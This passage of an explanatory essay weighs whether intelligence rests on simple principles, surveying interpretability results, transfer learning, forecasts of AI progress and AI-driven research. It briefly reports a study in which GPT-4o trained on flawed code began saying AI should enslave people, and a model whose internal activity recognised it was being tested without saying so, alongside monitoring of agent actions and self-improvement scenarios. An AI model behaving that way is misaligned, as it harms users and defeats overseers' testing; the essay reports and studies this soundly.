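| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account in several ways. A sum of five cosines explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores, and replacing the scores with this sum lowered the error on unseen pairs. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced it to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

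They also found that the circles had formed gradually, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. For part of its training, the network therefore contained both a lookup table and a compact algorithm for the same task.

Chance partly determines which circles a network uses. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how frequencies compete within each neuron, with the winner depending on their random starting strengths. Changing the training settings can also produce circuits that look like different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these are all versions of one abstract procedure, so whether two networks share a mechanism can depend on the level of detail at which they are compared.

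This is good evidence that ordinary training can find a compact algorithm, at least when a network has only one task to learn and an exact rule covers every case. Language models, by contrast, learn addition alongside many other tasks.

### Adding with a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models answer short arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. To find which components mattered, they recorded a model's internal activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and copied one component's activity into the calculation of 226 − 68. If this shifted the answer towards 38, they counted the component as important.

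The components identified in one model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, accounted for 96 percent of its performance on these sums. A few parts of the network carry the two numbers to the position where the answer will appear. Neurons in the later layers then raise the scores of possible answers, and this takes only about 200 neurons per layer.

Each of these neurons tends to follow a simple rule. For example, one was active for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and others responded when the first number was even. The team sorted 91 percent of the most important neurons into rule types like these.

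Rough rules can combine into an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158, the right answer, also fits the third. In the real models, many such rules each add a little to an answer's score, and none has to be perfectly reliable.

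Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on sums the rule covered, and by less on other sums. Switching off the neurons for several rules that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

On average, more rules applied to the sums that Llama got wrong than to those it got right, but in total they gave the correct answer less support. The team also examined copies of another model, Pythia, saved at different stages of its training. The rules had accumulated gradually, and there was no sign that the model had ever used a different method.

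The researchers defined these rule types themselves, and other definitions might reveal more order in what looks like a patchwork. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied three models, two of which Nikankin's team had also used. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line for size, and add them by rotation, much as Nanda's network does. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 could be responding to a position on a circle that repeats every ten numbers, so the two accounts may partly describe the same mechanism.

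Anthropic found a similar division of labour in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in March 2025. To add 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, while another calculated the last digit, 5, from 6 plus 9. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, the method taught at school. The neural pattern for adding 6 and 9 also appeared when the model calculated the year of a journal volume in a citation, so a small, specialised mechanism can be useful in more than one domain.

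The rules for short sums matter less when a model writes out its steps or runs a program, because the steps or program provide the algorithm that the network's neurons don't implement.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Kepler could predict where the planets would be by treating their orbits as ellipses, and Newton's law of gravitation later explained why the orbits have that shape. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict planets' positions would also learn the law of gravitation.

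Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. The training data recorded the positions of the planets and their sun at intervals of either a week or six months, and the network had to predict each next position. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

The team then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. They supplied 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and the network predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the network's predictions in five samples. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

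| | Force is proportional to |
| --- | --- |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance. Under those formulas, doubling a planet's distance from its sun would leave the pull unchanged, whereas the real pull would fall to a quarter. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search program found Newton's law in every sample.

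Vafa and colleagues also adapted the network to 100 small artificial tasks, each based on a simple function of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for physically different situations and different answers for similar ones. Because a few examples fit many generalisations, these answers show the network's inductive bias more directly than its accuracy on orbits does.

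Several objections limit what the experiment shows:

- **The network didn't need gravity.** The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so every planet followed a fixed ellipse and Kepler's rules were enough. This helps explain the failure, but it also supports the paper's main point, that excellent predictions don't require the underlying law.
- **The positions barely reveal a planet's mass.** A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path, for the same reason that a hammer and a feather fall together in a vacuum. The comparison model received the masses directly, so the contest was uneven. But the network did receive the positions, so this can't explain why the distance is missing from three formulas.
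- **The formulas may be poor fits.** The formulas for samples 2, 3 and 5 can only give values between 0.54 and 1, whatever the masses are. A search program may well produce something like this when it finds almost no pattern. The network probably had no law of gravity, rather than five different ones.
- **A different design might succeed.** Pablo Lemos and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law from orbital data in 2023, using a network with the laws of motion built in. In early 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that a transformer could learn to represent Newtonian forces with much weaker assumptions. Their key change was to let the network see only the immediate past, which stopped it from fitting a curve to the whole orbit.

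These results suggest that a network learns a compact law when its design makes the law easier to learn than the alternatives. The failure doesn't contradict the theorem that capable agents contain world models, because that theorem covers agents that carry out long plans, and this network only predicted positions.

Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place and flip discs, and adapted them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had discs of the wrong colour but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves. The networks had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict legal moves.

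### Do networks converge on the same representations?

A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and inputs that the network treats as similar get similar lists. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that the representations in different networks are becoming more alike as the networks improve. They found this pattern even between networks trained on images and networks trained on text. They think the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, and named the idea after Plato's theory that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

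Huh and colleagues compared networks by which items each one places close together, because two networks' lists may differ in length and order and so can't be compared number by number. Suppose we have 1,000 photographs with captions, including one of a beach. We find the ten photographs that a vision network places closest to the beach photograph, and the ten captions that a language model places closest to its caption. If three of the same scenes appear in both sets, the overlap is 30 percent. The similarity score is the average overlap across all 1,000 scenes.

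The best match between a vision network and a language model in the original study scored about 16 percent. This is far above the roughly 1 percent that unrelated networks would score, but more than eight in ten neighbours still differed.

Huh and colleagues also suggested what the networks might be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes the proposal, which uses a measure of how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

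PMI(a, b) = log( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

If rain appears in 10 percent of scenes, umbrellas appear in 10 percent, and both appear in 5 percent, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance. Photographs and sentences both reflect this pattern, so a vision network and a language model could, in principle, each learn it and place rain and umbrellas close together in its internal representations.

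The hypothesis predicts that larger and better language models will match human brain activity more closely. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews brain-scanning studies and finds the evidence for this broadly favourable, which gives the hypothesis some support.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) weakens the evidence for convergence by showing that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that the items no longer matched and measured how much similarity remained. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared, but networks still agreed on which items were close neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly reports that a network's performance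 is linked to its similarity to other networks only when similarity is measured by nearest neighbours.

Philosophers' objections concern what the similarity means. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* accepts that networks share structure but rejects the Platonic interpretation. It argues that the probabilities of events in the world aren't a representation, so representations can't converge to them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older puzzle about what a representation refers to. Suppose a network responds in the same way to horses and to cows seen on a dark night. It might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse or dimly lit cow". A second network that responded the same way would match it perfectly, but the match wouldn't show which description is right.

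The surviving result gives the unified view some encouraging but limited support. Networks with different designs represent some of the same things as similar, but shared training data may partly explain this, since people photograph and write about many of the same things. Two networks could also group their inputs identically but use entirely different rules to answer questions about them.

### When training in mathematics helps elsewhere

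Transfer is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another, and measuring it is a more practical way to test what abilities share. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) compared more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason, all of which did well on mathematics tests. The comparison covered other reasoning tasks, such as science questions and programming, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

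The transferability index divides a model's relative gain on other tasks by its relative gain in mathematics. For example, if a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60 percent, its relative gain is a half. If its programming score also rises from 50 to 55 percent, its relative gain there is a tenth, so the index is 0.2. A negative index means the model got worse at the other tasks. Some of the models transferred much of their improvement to other tasks, while others transferred none or got worse at them.

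These models differed in many ways, so the team ran a controlled comparison, training copies of one model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone by different methods. Copies trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, generally improved on other tasks too, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. Since the subject matter was the same, much of the difference came from the training method.

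Imitation trains a model on another writer's solutions, which may be unlike anything it would have written. Reinforcement learning makes the model's own successful answers more likely, so it usually changes the model less. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that how much a model forgets depends closely on how far training shifts its answers from the original ones.

How well training transfers also depends on the task it transfers to. In 2025, Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models in six areas. The models improved easily at mathematics, programming and science when trained in other areas, but they needed direct training to improve much at logic puzzles, simulating programs and reading tables. The first three areas are more common in the text that models are first trained on. Reinforcement learning may therefore bring out skills a model already has,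 along with general habits such as checking its work, more than it creates new skills.

Training a model on a narrow task can make it behave harmfully on unrelated ones. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers, such as that AI should enslave people, to about 20 percent of a set of questions unrelated to code. This didn't happen when the user in the training examples asked for the flawed code for a security class. The code was the same in both cases, so the model must have generalised from the apparent intention behind it.

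The damage spread beyond programming, so at least some of a model's behaviour depends on mechanisms that many tasks share, and the model is not purely a patchwork of separate skills. But practice in mathematics helped with reading tables much less than one would expect if the model had a single general ability.

### The retreat from full explanation

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely, by breaking them down into understandable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within about 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, and the team had more urgent work, including investigations of real misbehaviour by AI systems. Newer models can also solve more problems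 without writing down their reasoning, so monitoring them by reading what they write is becoming less reliable.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and other members explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda had led the work on modular addition, the field's best example of a complete explanation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of the more promising tools for studying trained networks. The method trains one copy of a language model to describe a piece of internal activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. It rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases in which the model's internal activity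 represented the situation as a test, though its output didn't mention this. Such descriptions can be useful even though the method doesn't look for the mechanism by which the network reached its conclusion.

Plausible explanations can also be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistical methods found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. Many interpretability methods similarly give plausible explanations of networks that have random connections and have learned nothing. The modular addition result is much less likely to have this problem, because the formula predicts the network's outputs and removing the formula's frequencies from the network destroys its ability to do modular addition.

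Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters, though others in the field have become more pessimistic. Researchers had long worried about a neuron in an early vision network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and they concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of room. Cammarata instead blames flaws in the old designs and weak research tools. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that early network made sense, but when a network of the same size was trained on the same data with later design improvements, at least 99 percent did.

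*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes related work at Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activity in one kind of large model raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. If these findings hold up, researchers may be able to read networks much more easily than they feared. But large networks have so many neurons that being able to read each one wouldn't amount to a compact theory.

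A complete description of a language model must be long, because the model stores so many unrelated facts. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to record, so a model that stores the birthdays of 100,000 people needs about 850,000 bits for those alone. Nobody could derive these birthdays from a general principle. Any simplicity must therefore lie in how the model uses its facts, such as in planning or drawing conclusions.

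Researchers' failure to find such simplicity is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist, as Marr warned about theories in general. Nanda's network has more than 200,000 parameters, which look like noise until someone converts them into frequencies. The researchers had good reason to try this because mathematicians already knew that addition on a clock is a rotation. Nobody knows the corresponding mathematics for writing a contract or planning an experiment, or whether there is any.

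## What each view predicts for building AI, and what happened

People who build AI must decide what to work on before anyone knows whether such mathematics exists. Under the unified view, they should build one general system and expect training in one subject to help with others. Under the patchwork view, they should specialise and test every job separately, because a system that does one job well may fail at the next. Suppose a hospital wants AI to read X-rays and plan nurses' shifts. A manager who holds the unified view would buy the strongest general model and try it on a few examples of each job, while one who holds the patchwork view would buy a separate product for each job and test both thoroughly.

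Oldenburg and colleagues find similar differences in the everyday practice of AI research. Those they call realists believe that intelligence is a single universal process, which those they call pluralists deny.

| Practice | Realists | Pluralists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | Combine scores from many subjects into one ranking | Test each subject separately and refuse to combine the scores |
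| Architecture | One general-purpose model | A specialised model for each kind of task |
| Explanation of failures | An engineering problem that more data or a larger model can fix | A sign that the machine works in a fundamentally different way from people |
| Risk | A highly capable general system, which calls for safety principles that hold everywhere | Harms in particular settings, such as biased court software, each with its own remedy |

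The two groups can therefore expect different things from the same failure. When GPT-4 planned badly in 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft described planning as a missing component that further engineering could add. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, had already warned against treating success at narrow tasks as a first step towards general intelligence. She repeated the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this was like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon. Since 2023, more training has made models much better at long problems, as Bubeck expected. Their mistakes on easy questions still mostly involve pictures.

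AI companies do things from both columns. They train one general model but publish separate scores for programming, mathematics and science, and run separate tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Regulators also draw on both. Oldenburg and colleagues give the European Union's AI Act as an example of pluralist regulation because it sorts systems by use. Software that screens job applicants, for example, faces stricter rules than a spam filter. But the Act also regulates general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train.

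### Building in the principles of thought

In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), Goyal and Bengio made one of the most explicit recent attempts to build AI from principles. They hypothesized that a few principles could explain intelligence, "rather than an encyclopedic list of heuristics". They thought neural networks had succeeded partly because of good inductive biases, and that more data and computing power would not be enough without more such biases.

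Goyal and Bengio looked to conscious thought for inductive biases, the assumptions a learner starts with. They described an inductive bias as "training data in disguise", since a learner that starts with a correct assumption needs fewer examples. They thought that neural networks were good at fast, habitual processing but lacked the slow, deliberate kind that people use in new situations. For example, a driver on a familiar road can chat with a passenger, but needs to concentrate when roadworks block the way.

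One of their proposals was a **narrow workspace**. It comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars's theory that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and compete to write to a small shared memory that they can all read. Because this memory holds so little at once, deliberate thinking has to proceed in steps.

In a network, attention can decide what gets in. Suppose three modules offer messages with relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0. The usual formula gives each message a weight of

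e^score / (sum of e^score over all the messages)

which makes 67, 24 and 9 percent. Ordinary "soft" attention blends the three messages in these proportions. "Hard" attention picks one of them, with these percentages as the odds, and so resembles a mind that has one thought at a time. Soft attention is easier to train, because a small change in the scores makes a small change in the result.

Goyal, Bengio and colleagues built networks with a shared workspace in 2021 and reported improvements on small tasks. The leading language models still use soft attention and have no separate workspace, but training them to write out their reasoning gave them something similar. The model chooses each word from many possible words, and that word is then available to all later steps. The resemblance is loose, because later steps can also use internal activity that never appears in the text.

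Another proposal was **local change**, the assumption that when the world changes, usually only a few of its causes have changed. For example, a program might learn how rain slows traffic, using ten levels of rain and ten of congestion. It stores how often each level of rain occurs, which takes 9 numbers because the tenth follows from the rest, and how often each level of congestion occurs at each level of rain, which takes 90. If the program is then used in a wetter city where people drive the same way, it has to relearn only the 9 rain frequencies. A program that instead stores how often each level of congestion occurs, and how likely each level of rain is at each level of congestion, may have to relearn all 99 numbers.

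Bengio and other colleagues had shown in small simulations in 2019 that a learner adapts faster if it has cause and effect the right way round. But developers of large models haven't built in this kind of causal structure. Instead, they train on data from so many situations that few new ones are completely unfamiliar. Goyal and Bengio had noted that even a good assumption may help less when there is a huge amount of data.

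They correctly said that networks in 2020 lacked step-by-step reasoning, but they were probably wrong that builders would need new designs to provide it. That ability came mostly from more training, much as the bitter lesson predicts.

### The forecasts of 2010

A decade earlier, Salamon and colleagues had worked out what the two views imply for the future of AI. They called the underlying question the "intelligibility of intelligence", meaning how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple principles.

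If general principles of intelligence exist, progress depends on someone discovering them, and programs may look unimpressive until then. Human-level AI could therefore arrive with little warning, through a conceptual breakthrough. Once machines surpass people, they can use the same principles to design better machines, and will have a large advantage over human designers. Machine intelligence might then grow suddenly. But people who understand the principles could build systems transparent enough to be shown safe in advance.

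If intelligence doesn't follow from simple principles, every improvement would take another special trick, so progress would be gradual. Builders would copy heuristics from the brain, because repeating evolution's search would take too much computing power. The finished systems would be black boxes, too complicated to prove anything about or to control in advance.

On this argument, AI is more dangerous if intelligence rests on simple principles, because machines may improve too fast for anyone to react. But people would also have a better chance of proving a machine safe. Salamon and colleagues thought the evidence weakly favoured simple principles, but stressed how preliminary it was.

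| Forecast about | If simple principles exist | If they don't | Events up to December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of progress | A conceptual breakthrough | More hardware, or many special tricks | More hardware, used by general methods |
| Warning | Little | Plenty | Years of visible progress, with sudden gains on some tasks |
| AI that designs AI | A large advantage over people | A smaller advantage | Ahead of experts at some research tasks, behind at others |
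| Growth past human level | Sudden | Gradual | Rapid improvement, but too early to judge |
| Safety | Transparent designs that people can show to be safe | Black boxes | Black boxes |

The first row shows a problem with how Salamon and colleagues divided the possibilities. They counted the gradual addition of hardware as a sign that intelligence is not simple. But extra hardware helps only if some method can use it, and faster computers never overcame the limits of the General Problem Solver. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew at least fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, or about a millionfold in a decade. Builders could turn that growth into better models because the same few methods kept working at every size. Ideas such as the transformer were important, but no single discovery took AI from unimpressive to human level.

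The public also got more warning than a sudden breakthrough would have given. Average performance rose smoothly enough for companies to forecast it, although particular abilities sometimes seemed to appear suddenly. Oldenburg and colleagues describe the pluralist explanation that pass-or-fail tests make steady improvement look abrupt. The jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole answer to be right. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time solves 11 percent of such problems. At 90 percent per step it solves 35 percent, and at 98 percent it solves 82 percent.

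As predicted, builders copied human heuristics instead of repeating evolution, but unexpectedly, they took them from people's writing rather than their brains. Salamon and colleagues had also predicted that if progress came through neuroscience and intelligence was simple, people would build AI inspired by the brain before they could copy a whole brain. Early neural networks borrowed some ideas from neuroscience, but most later progress didn't depend on it, so this prediction was never properly tested.

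### How much AI research does AI do?

The forecasts about AI that designs AI are the hardest to check, because most of the evidence is inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes ways to track it. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

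IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the figure. In July, the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its work records and internal messages and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's role in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but did none of it without people.

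The estimate has an obvious weakness, which is that an AI model rated the contribution of AI models. It also measures a share of the work rather than speed. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else went at the old pace, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI assistance with the other tasks would raise this. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

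*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

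Controlled tests are easier to interpret. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments. Each model designed experiments for eight open-ended research problems, and the same coding agent carried them all out, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. The study also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. A model that matched that attempt's score with half the computing got an efficiency of 2. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, got 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight problems.

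This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores show no such acceleration. Efficiency can accelerate without the scores doing so if human experts improve slowly after a good start. Suppose an expert scores 60 after 10 hours of computing, 63 after 20 and 65 after 40. A model that scores 65 after 10 hours is only five points ahead of the expert at 10 hours, but four times as efficient. The three-month figure therefore shouldn't be read as a doubling of research ability in general.

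Models do worse when they have to judge which research is worthwhile. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly 60 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent and the estimated agreement among people was 77 percent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers for six days, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the papers judged that the agents had made no substantial progress on the questions.

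These abilities are improving. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment on difficult choices about the next step in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. For now, AI speeds up research most where a person has already chosen the problem, so it doesn't yet have the broad advantage over human designers that Salamon and colleagues expected of superhuman machines.

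### Why the forecasts came apart

Salamon and colleagues treated intelligibility as a single quantity, so they expected their forecasts to succeed or fail together. But the source of progress depends mainly on the learning procedure, while transparency depends on the mechanism the procedure produces. A simple procedure can produce a mechanism that nobody understands, as natural selection did. Someone who had distinguished the procedure from the mechanism in 2010 could have predicted that progress would come from general methods and that the resulting systems would be hard to understand.

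How fast AI improves depends on more than whether intelligence has simple principles, so it was a mistake to infer a sudden takeoff from such principles alone, or a slow one from their absence. Even with a simple theory of intelligence, researchers might still need months of experiments on scarce chips to build a better machine. Without one, an AI that can try thousands of special tricks a day might still improve very quickly.

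### One insight or many tools

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of AI progress on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. Hanson thought that a capable mind consists mostly of content, a huge stock of facts and tools that each help with some range of tasks. He admired Lenat for taking this idea seriously in the Cyc project. He argued that no single tool gives its inventor much of a lead, because rivals soon copy it, buy it or find another. He thought AI might eventually make the world economy grow far faster, but that the gains would be spread over many organisations, as they were after the invention of farming and factories.

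Yudkowsky thought a few insights into design could matter more than all the content, since a good enough learner can acquire the content on its own. He thought a small team might have these insights first. Its AI could then improve its own design, use the improved design to find further improvements, and get far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours.

He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to further improvements worth k times as much, then an initial improvement worth 1 grows to

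1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is less than 1. With a k of 0.5, the total is 2, and with 0.9 it is 10. At 1 or above, the total has no limit. A small change in the design of an AI could therefore make an enormous difference if k was already close to 1.

They also disagreed about human evolution. Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains have much the same design as chimpanzees' brains but are three or four times as large, yet humans have been to the moon. He argued that a modest change in design had made a vast difference. Hanson replied that people's main advantage is culture, which lets them keep and share one another's discoveries, and that culture took tens of thousands of years to build up.

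In 2017, AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without training on human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a fairly simple design had made centuries of human knowledge about Go unnecessary. Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task, and that a broad range of jobs would still need many different tools.

Language models have since shown that one kind of learner can acquire the content for a very broad range of jobs. This is closer to Yudkowsky's expectation than to Hanson's hopes for Cyc. But the learners needed a vast amount of human writing, so Hanson was right that content matters a great deal. His view of who would build the machines has also held up better than Yudkowsky's. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of money and hardware, and several companies have models of similar ability. Runaway improvement is still an open question. AI's growing part in AI research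 should raise k, but nobody has reliably measured k.

### Can a theory of ideal agents make real systems safer?

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Salamon and Rayhawk wrote their paper and Yudkowsky has long worked, also hoped for designs that people could show to be safe. So they studied idealised agents, asking for example how a perfectly rational agent should make decisions or reason about itself. A theory of such agents helps with safety only if it constrains the systems that people actually build.

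Shah's doubt about layers applies here, since a theory of rational agents may be too imprecise to support all the layers between it and a working AI system. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, Demski might expect a more precise theory, while Soares and Yudkowsky would probably answer that even an imprecise one can support several layers. The same wiki page also objects that even an exact theory of how to build agents from scratch might not apply to AI built in some other way. This objection has become much stronger since then, because developers train networks without designing what goes on inside them. The theorems about world models partly avoid it, since they cover any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its design. But they don't establish what the agent wants, which is what a safety researcher most needs to know.

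Demski accepted that developers might reach powerful AI blindly, by applying enough tricks and computing power. He saw this as a reason to do more theory, because people would then be building systems they understood very poorly. He hoped that learning how to build an agent from the ground up would also help people predict, at least roughly, what a trained system will do. The success of black-box systems therefore doesn't refute the case for theory, though it does mean that a theory has to help with trained networks to be useful in time.

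Anthropic's present safeguards look very different from the proofs imagined in 2010. IT之家 reports that the company's systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked some 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review roughly the 50 most serious. Such monitoring doesn't require a theory of intelligence, but it can miss harms that nobody thought to look for.

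In 2020 Ngo restated the disagreement he had described as a choice between momentum and fitness. He now thought the question was how much people can learn about the actual systems they worry about by studying the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. He treated whether intelligence follows laws as a separate question. Scientists worked out how voltage, current and resistance are related before they knew that electricity in a wire is a flow of electrons. Researchers might similarly find laws for how intelligent systems behave, even if "perfect rationality" is as meaningless as a perfectly fit organism. He doubted that adapting an incoherent ideal to limited computers would make it useful.

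Demski replied that much of MIRI's work was already about limits. His main example was logical induction, a method for reasoning about mathematical facts one hasn't had time to work out, which MIRI researchers published in 2016. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the millionth digit of pi might reasonably give each possible digit a probability of one in ten. The method works like a betting market on such statements, adjusting the prices so that no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits without risking unlimited losses. On this account, a rational agent improves its beliefs over time but doesn't have to be perfect. Demski admitted that the method still needs a massive amount of computing.

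He also defended idealisation more generally, pointing out that probability theory began with gambling games and that people now use it to handle uncertainty in medicine, insurance and everyday life, although nobody reasons perfectly. This is a good reply to the claim that ideals are useless, but it doesn't show that the ideal of a perfectly rational agent will be as useful as probability. So far, engineers have made language models safer mostly by studying and testing the models themselves.

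Ngo has since become more hopeful about general principles of another kind. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he suggests that agency follows the same principles at every scale, so AI safety researchers can learn from the study of economies, societies and politics. If he is right, studying how companies keep their departments working towards a common goal could help researchers understand conflicts between goals inside one AI system.
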